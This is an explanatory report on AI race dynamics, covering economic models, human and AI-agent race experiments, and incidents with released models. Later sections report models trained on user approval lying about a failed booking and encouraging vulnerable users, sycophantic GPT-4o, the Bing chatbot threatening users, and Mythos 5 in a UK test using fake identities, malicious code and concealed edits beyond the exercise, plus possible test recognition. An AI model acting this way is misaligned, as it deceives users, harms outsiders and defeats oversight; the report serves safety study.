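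Faster progress on safety also helps, even though it makes racing a little less dangerous. When the threshold rises quickly, companies give up less growth by staying below it. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the cutoff for joint pacing would drop from 4% to 1%.

### Hidden capabilities

The threat of a renewed race can sustain this restraint. Each company keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and races from then on if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker if a breach goes unnoticed for a while. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so one could race in secret and build a lead before its rival responded.

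Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. In the example, a hazard of 5% allows pacing to continue with a delay of up to about 23 months. At 4.2%, just above the cutoff, a delay of five months makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

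*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion paper, models companies that decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. If they learn only later that a rival has stopped, they push the technology further and the risk of ruin rises.

Armstrong and colleagues found instead that ignorance was safest. The teams in their model make only one choice, so learning about a rival only tells them how much safety to give up. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a rival's move, so information lets them catch cheating. Their model is closer to the present industry, where companies release AI systems repeatedly. Armstrong's result may still apply near the end of a race, if a company believes its next system will decide the outcome before anyone can respond.

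### How much a common rule might slow development

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan compares three competing labs with the same labs under a common rule that maximises their joint profits. In the model, the competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% probability of catastrophe on the way. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the probability falls to about 6%.

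Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group imagined outside assessors judging that a full-speed transition would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a strict safety regime could lower that chance to about 40%. It gave these numbers, along with the three companies, "for the sake of example", and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of the transition and the difficulty of alignment.

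In Gan's model, labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research (a fixed 5%) and research that makes their models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. The lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership, although the others keep something too.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan sets the cost of waiting for profits at 0.25% a month. Each of the three labs counts only its own third of the damage its haste does to the group, which triples the reduction in hazard it requires from 0.0025 to 0.0075. Delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize, which adds 0.075. A racing lab therefore accepts the month only if it lowers the total hazard by at least about 0.083, or roughly 8.3 percentage points when risks are small. Under the common rule, the labs count all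 the damage, and one of them gets the prize whatever their speed, so they accept any month that lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025.

| Case in Gan's model | Computing power for capability research | Length of the transition | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
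| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The best common rule is close to a complete halt. Labs still reach the end under this rule because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even 0.06% of it eventually becomes a lot. A government would probably find limiting the delay to 12 months easier to defend, but that removes less than half of the danger.

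In Gan's model, if one lab alone adopts the common-rule share, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that would come from binding all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments and expect rivals to respond by slowing down, which the rivals in Gan's model also do, but not nearly enough.

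More safety research doesn't stop the race. If every lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, as the audits in a White House accord of September 2026 might encourage, racing labs also raise their capability research to 75%. The risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% if labs do the same amount of safety research under a common rule on speed.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set if each immediately published all its findings about capability, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would move all of them closer to danger. But he warns that in practice labs publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals would also read what they publish.

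### Where Gan's calibration fails

Gan's model can't test whether labs would race for 18 months at this level of effort, because he assumes they would. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strong the competition for the prize must be for them to choose that share. A one-year head start would have to multiply a lab's odds of winning against a rival by about 2.5. That figure is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

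The model's figures of 69 months and 6% depend on how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan assumes that a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later level of capability. He derived this by treating the AI Futures Project's 40% figure as the result of a 12-month pause, although the group gave it for a regime in which assessors limit each company's risk. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's model the labs would not slow down even under the common rule.

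The calibration also fails if the full-speed transition takes less than about 13 months or its risk is below about 11.8%, because no prize then makes labs settle on spending exactly half their computing power on capability research. Labs can still race in these cases. If Gan keeps the prize competition at its original strength and shortens the transition to 12 months, the labs spend the maximum of 95%. If the risk is low enough, impatience and disregard for the other labs' losses would push them past 50% even without a prize.

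At a full-speed risk of 25%, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. Gan measures how much of this reduction comes from addressing competition for the prize by removing the prize's reward for speed and the labs' disregard for each other's losses, one at a time and in both orders. On average, the prize accounts for 65% of the reduction when the full-speed risk is 75%, but only 44% when it is 25%. If the danger is moderate, making labs pay for the harm they do to others may therefore help as much as weakening competition for the prize.

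### How the assumptions produce the answers

The models differ on three points that largely decide their results.

| Model | What safety costs | Who bears a catastrophe | What second place gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A lower score in the race | Every team | Depends on enmity |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources that could buy speed | Every firm | Much less than first place |
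| Tan | Time before deployment | Both players equally | Almost nothing |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Slower growth while safety catches up | Both companies | Continuing profits, lower if further behind |
| Gan | Time, with safety spending fixed | Every lab | Something, but not the main prize |

All five models assume that faster development is more dangerous. This assumption is the alignment tax, the first of the five steps in the argument. The models leave out customers who abandon a faulty product and fixes that make a product both better and safer, so they are most relevant to faults that stay hidden until they do great harm.

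If a catastrophe would harm every company, each has a selfish reason to want the whole industry to slow down, which is why the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down without government intervention. But a company that stays out of the race is still exposed to the catastrophe, which is why the players in Tan's model rush. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a company's restraint changes what its rival does. If a disaster would ruin only the company that caused it, waiting for others to try first would be much more attractive.

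Rivalry can even cause delay. Tan cites earlier work by Weeds on patent races, in which enough uncertainty about a technology leads both competitors to hold back at first. A company might also wait to see whether a rival's new assistant fails in public, though this would reveal little about faults that take years to show.

All five models also treat catastrophe as a single event that ends the game. This fits the sudden route fairly well but not the gradual route, in which there may be no particular moment when profits stop and a company could grow richer throughout the decline. Under any of these models, a developer whose profits were rising would have no reason to slow down.

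The models show that shared self-interest might not be enough to keep careful companies out of a dangerous race. Whether today's companies are in that position is unknown, since nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic or the hazard of their next models. Small errors in such estimates could change the conclusion. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, companies can't sustain a safe pace when the hazard is 3% a year but can at 5%, and no existing test can distinguish the two. The example also assumes that the companies agree on the hazard, which real ones may not. If one company believes it is 3% and the other 7%, the first will expect to gain by racing, and the second will then lose its reason to wait.

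## Laboratory experiments on racing and on training for market success

Mathematical models of AI races assume that companies choose their best move, but real people copy each other, misjudge odds and sometimes behave better than their incentives encourage. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which people compete in simplified races. Other researchers have trained language models to win customers or approval, then checked whether the models became less honest.

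### A two-player race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Each round also paid points:

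- If both chose Safe, each got 1 point.
- If both chose Unsafe, each got 2 points.
- If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

The winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups of players. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but losers faced none.

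The rules imply the following expected earnings, in points, for a player in a race of nine rounds, which is the average length.

| What the players do | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never | 109 | 103 | 99 |

The bottom row shows how strong the temptation to play Unsafe is. Even at the 90% maximum, a single Unsafe move wins the race against a cautious rival and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. But if both players play Unsafe in every round, they end up much worse off than two cautious players, except in the 10% group, where they do no worse on average.

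Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to influence the choice. The data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their taste for gambling did not predict their choices.

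The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people had played in the other two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but once the researchers accounted for nationality and other characteristics, they could no longer distinguish the gap from chance. This group played months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Its result is therefore not clear evidence that people respond to a large enough change in risk.

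### Copying a rival and falling behind

After both hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the players' moves. Such exploratory findings need confirmation in a new experiment, because searching a large dataset for patterns will probably reveal some that arose by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, equivalent to a probability of about 70% rather than 50%. Part of this may come from lasting differences between pairs, since two aggressive players will look as if they are copying each other. When the researchers allowed for such differences, the association was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

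The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than those who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again. Choosing Unsafe also helps players get ahead, so the effect of their position is hard to separate from their tendency to choose Unsafe.

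The experiment assumes the first two of the five steps, because its rules make caution slower and reward those who skip it. It tests part of the third step, whether people then cut corners, and participants did so more than half the time. But every participant had a rival, so the results don't show how much competition contributed. The unsafe option had the higher payoff in every round whatever the rival did, so someone playing alone might have chosen it just as often.

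Unlike an AI catastrophe, the game's setback hurts only the player who took the risk. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who matches every move will tie and can expect 7 points. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe in the other eight rounds will narrowly lose the race but keep 16.6 points without any risk. If the winner's setback also wiped out the loser's points, the player who chose Safe once would keep those 16.6 points in only one race out of ten.

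A shared catastrophe would therefore make it less attractive to let a reckless rival win. Tan's model suggests that this would lead to more racing. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 might not gamble with a stranger's. This experiment can't measure which effect is stronger, but one with a shared setback could.

The stakes were also small, since participants received a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5. The head of an AI company has far more to gain from winning, but also has much longer than two minutes to decide, and has employees, lawyers and regulators who may object to a dangerous release.

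### AI agents in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, people 56%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk much more than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

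Telling a model that its company's executive loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding players had no such clear effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The payoffs changed along with the number of players, so these results don't refute the theoretical prediction that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous.

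It is also doubtful that the models understood the game well enough for their moves to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its grasp of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the effect of the next move only 22%. This model was not one of the seven in the main comparison, and those may follow the game better. But they were not given the same test, so a low rate of Unsafe moves could reflect either caution or a failure to understand the game.

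These results therefore provide little evidence about how AI would run a company. But they suggest that an AI agent's caution may depend heavily on what the company using it asks for. If so, competitive pressure on the company would also affect the agent's decisions.

### Role-playing the race

Real developers also lobby governments, make agreements and hide their research. The role-playing game Intelligence Rising includes all of this. Players usually form four teams, representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

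The company teams generally raced each other. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. They usually cooperated only after a government stepped in, and even then a company might sign a treaty limiting its research and continue the work in secret. When all research was public, the companies almost always tried to advance as fast as possible, whereas the labs in Gan's model slow down if they publish everything at once.

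These findings rely on the memories of three facilitators, with written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had also helped design the game, and deliberately made companies race ahead of any government that failed to act early. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and people playing a game about an AI race probably expect to race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases. The games are useful for finding ways an agreement might fail, but they can't show how often real companies would behave like this.

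### Training a model to win customers

Training a product on what sells can also make it less honest, even if no one at the company decides to take a risk. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 8 billion parameters each.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

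1. The model reads a product description and writes two pitches.
2. Twenty simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, comment on the pitches and pick the one they prefer.
3. The researchers train the model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, the model also learns to predict the customers' comments.

The researchers then had the trained models write about new products, candidates and articles. Simulated audiences compared the results with the untrained models' work, and the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check for false or harmful content. They had instructed all the models to be truthful.

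Training made the messages slightly more popular. In sales, the trained Llama won about 56% of the choices against its untrained version (50% would be a tie), while Qwen barely improved. The trained models won 52% to 55% in elections and 52% to 58% on social media.

The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Content | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
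|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
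| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Some of the increases sound much larger in relative terms. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57%, but that is only about five more misleading pitches per thousand. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, which is harder to dismiss, although more than 95% of its posts still passed the check for disinformation.

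The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs results from different training runs, which makes the tradeoff between success and honesty look neater than it was. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the version of the training that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14% rise came from a different version. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

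The false claims were often mundane. One pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular, so greater success did not always come with less accuracy. The results also depended on the type of audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters defined only by details such as age and income, populism and misrepresentation in sales still rose on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

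### How much of the advantage came from false claims

El and Zou also showed sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56%). This closely matches the simulation, which suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to what people find appealing. But the participants judged whole pitches, so the result doesn't show that false claims made them want to buy.

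The table suggests that false claims contributed little to the trained Llama model's advantage. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the pitches from the version that people saw. Even if each of these had won only because of a false claim, they would account for at most 2.6 of the six percentage points by which the model beat its untrained version. The rest must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. A company could have discarded every flagged pitch and kept more than half of its advantage. The trade-off was even worse for Qwen's sales pitches, where misrepresentation rose but sales hardly did.

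This bears on the first step of the argument, that aligning a system takes time or reduces performance. Removing the flagged falsehoods seems to reduce sales only slightly. A company would still have to look for them, and may not bother if customers don't notice. In a real shop, though, some customers would find out that the case wasn't silicone and return it. Nobody in the experiment received a product, so it can't test the second step, whether misleading pitches would stay profitable for long.

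The training also involved no rival company. Each model's drafts competed only with each other, so a monopoly that wanted more sales could train a model in the same way. Competition matters if it pushes companies to use such training before checking the results, which El and Zou assume but do not test. Some suppliers do limit such training. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election content, but they found no comparable restriction for sales.

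Bargaining gives a model a more direct reason to mislead, because one side's gain in price is the other's loss. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to get the best deal for itself. The model became more deceptive, although the training never rewarded deception and included a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. When buyer and seller trained together, they settled into a one-sided pattern that left the pair worse off overall. An honest negotiator might therefore lose to a trained one, and two trained negotiators could both have done better.

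### Training on users' approval

Companies want customers to be happy with an assistant they have bought, and a thumbs-up is an easy way to measure that. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models to earn approval from simulated users. The starting model, Llama-3-8B, had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the tests.

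In one test, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error. Because training rewarded satisfied users, the assistant learned after a few rounds to say that the booking had succeeded. This is the same fault as in the hypothetical assistant that reports unfinished tasks as done.

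In another test, users told the assistant about problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave better ratings if it encouraged them to give in. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. At that rate, a check with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

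Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on those tests, so a developer could have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking test, this stopped the assistant from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is harder for an inspector to catch because it is sometimes good advice.

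These results support part of the fourth step, that faults can build up without anyone noticing. They also show that a model can treat people differently depending on what they will tolerate, even without a long-term plan. Similar problems appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. However, all the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how they would react. Some real people reward bad advice, but nobody knows whether they are common enough, or similar enough, for a model to learn the same behavior from them.

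### When business training did not increase lying

The model that described the watch case as silicone may have been guessing rather than lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates lies from mistakes by first asking a model what a customer is owed, without mentioning the company's interests. If the model answers correctly, for example that the customer is entitled to a refund to their card, it then plays a customer service agent for a company that would rather not pay. The agent's instructions mention the company's interest but never tell it to lie.

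The researchers tested 18 models, including leading commercial ones, on 112 cases. Some models rarely lied, while others lied in several kinds of business. Training with rewards that favoured the business did not significantly increase lying, but training for honesty significantly reduced it.

This is evidence that commercial training doesn't always make a model dishonest, and it suggests that developers can improve honesty when they try. It doesn't directly contradict El and Zou, because many of the false claims they counted may have been careless inventions, which a benchmark limited to facts the model knows would mostly miss. It is harder to reconcile with the booking assistant's lying, because that assistant had received the error message. But lying earned the assistant better ratings from the user it deceived, whereas a customer who is denied a refund has a strong reason to check what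 they were told.

### From small models to released products

El and Zou trained their models on about a thousand examples for each task. Leading developers train far larger models for many purposes at once, including honesty, and test them before release. A more capable model might be better at keeping to the facts, or better at misleading people without saying anything false. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a much larger model.

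*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, comes closer to a commercial release. It used a model of 70 billion parameters and real users of the company's chatbot. Users can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, but people who give more hearts on their first day are more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. This correlation doesn't prove that earning more hearts makes people stay.

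The researchers trained a second model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They made one version with a small weight on hearts and another with three times that weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the first received 9.7% more hearts than a model without this reward, and the second received 28% more.

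The models became more cheerful, and too much emphasis on hearts led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", a harmless example of a proxy replacing the goal. More seriously, the reward tended to count against refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused a request, even when it was right to refuse. In the researchers' own tests, safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions, while helpfulness scores also fell in both but fell further in the version that put more weight on hearts.

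Meta's researchers noticed these drawbacks because they measured them, and they recommended checking helpfulness, accuracy and safety before releasing a model trained this way. They thought the smaller weight was a healthy balance. A competitor that chose the larger weight would have gained nearly three times as many extra hearts.

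## Faults in released AI systems and how the market responded

OpenAI had a similar problem to Meta's in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, using a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why its checks did not catch the fault before release.

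### How approval ratings taught GPT-4o to flatter

The updated model praised its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, repeats an example from Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs, and it supplied them.

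During training, OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and likely to please. OpenAI believes the update weakened its main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. A modest change in the signals' weights can reverse what a model learns. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

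The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company suspects that together they were enough to cause the fault.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured flattery, and the small number of ordinary users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers worried about the change in tone, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically reported flattery, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than a few experts' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

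A usage measure therefore influenced the release. The trial recorded ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that people in the trial were also more likely to return to the new version daily. OpenAI mentions no rival in its account.

OpenAI finished rolling out the new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, users' complaints and the company's own monitoring had made the model's sycophancy obvious, so OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a brief fault could reach many of them. The statement didn't estimate how many people had acted on bad advice or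 say whether OpenAI had lost any customers.

This episode supports the third step of the argument, that developers release poorly aligned systems, and here OpenAI did so despite some warning. It counts against the fourth step, because engineers removed the fault before it could build up. But the flattery was so exaggerated that people noticed it at once, and a milder version might have lasted much longer. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy than a quick thumbs-up, although people can be satisfied with bad advice for years.

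### Customers who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. In the company's tests, GPT-5 flattered users in less than 6% of conversations designed to elicit flattery, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. But many users had grown attached to the old model and complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026, when the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

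OpenAI kept offering the milder version of GPT-4o, without the April update, because customers asked for it, even though the company knew it was more prone to flattery than its replacement. People also liked the model for other reasons, such as its writing style. OpenAI was also facing legal costs. That August, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT sued the company, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o's original release in 2024 to get ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

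Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported more direct evidence of competitive pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One of the company's goals was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This message came two months after the company brought back GPT-4o, so it can't explain that decision. But it shows that managers saw a conflict between making the model safer and making it more popular, and that competition made this conflict more urgent.

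### Bing and the contest with Google in 2023

A rival's influence is easier to see in Microsoft's launch of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. The chatbot used a model from OpenAI and came out the day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google.

In long conversations, the Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose published the conversation on 16 February, and the next day Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation, a limit it relaxed over the following weeks.

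Microsoft had tested earlier versions of the chatbot in several countries, and one user had complained on a Microsoft support forum the previous November that it was rude. Nobody has shown that this complaint reached the people who decided on the launch. Microsoft said the trouble mostly arose in conversations of 15 or more questions.

The episode seems to have done Microsoft little harm. According to the web analytics firm StatCounter, Bing had about 3.4% of worldwide searches at the end of 2023, slightly more than before the launch, so being first had not gained it much either.

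Investors were harsher on Google. Its parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day after people noticed that an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. Investors appear to have punished the error, but some may have sold because they feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. A penalty for falling behind would encourage a company to hurry.

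### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a more dangerous kind of fault. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which seven models had to break into a simulated network and find protected data. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

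In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called this behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

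AISI discovered the attack because the model had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the first unsanctioned actions had taken place three days earlier. AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to conclude it could not solve the exercise by legitimate means, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But the model also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise.

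### Whether Mythos 5 was on the market

Mythos 5 was already in commercial use at the time of the test, but only by invitation. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June alongside Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards and was open to everyone. US export controls interrupted access in June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, more than three weeks before the test.

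According to AISI, nobody could buy the models in the configurations it tested. The tested and released configurations may differ less for Mythos 5 than for other models, since invited customers also receive it without Fable 5's safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Before the launch, Anthropic had rated the model's misaligned behaviour as low, similar to its older model Opus 4.8. The company later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that in four other incidents, all in cyber exercises that a contractor's mistake had left connected to the internet. In one of them, Anthropic found, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's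 database.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had misread the evidence in ways that let them continue the task. It also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low.

To release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, Anthropic made its filters against misuse stricter than it would have liked, so they sometimes blocked harmless requests. Its tests, however, missed a danger that came from the model itself rather than from customers misusing it. Nothing in the launch announcement suggests that Anthropic skipped a test to beat a rival.

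### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the attack was an isolated event by putting eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it wrote down when it did not try.

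| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
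| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is only partly reassuring, because a more capable model might overcome the obstacles that stopped GPT-5.5 from attacking. OpenAI's two later models did attack, and the newer one attacked more often. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave differently towards real people.

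Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked. They were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising tests. Ofria had the same difficulty with digital organisms that slowed their copying only in his test environment.

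Anthropic thinks changes in training probably helped, and found that adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. In Anthropic's simulation based on the Python incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The rate for Mythos 5.1 was a hundred times its rate in the table. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, but the gap is so large that neither figure reliably indicates how often the model would misbehave when working for a customer.

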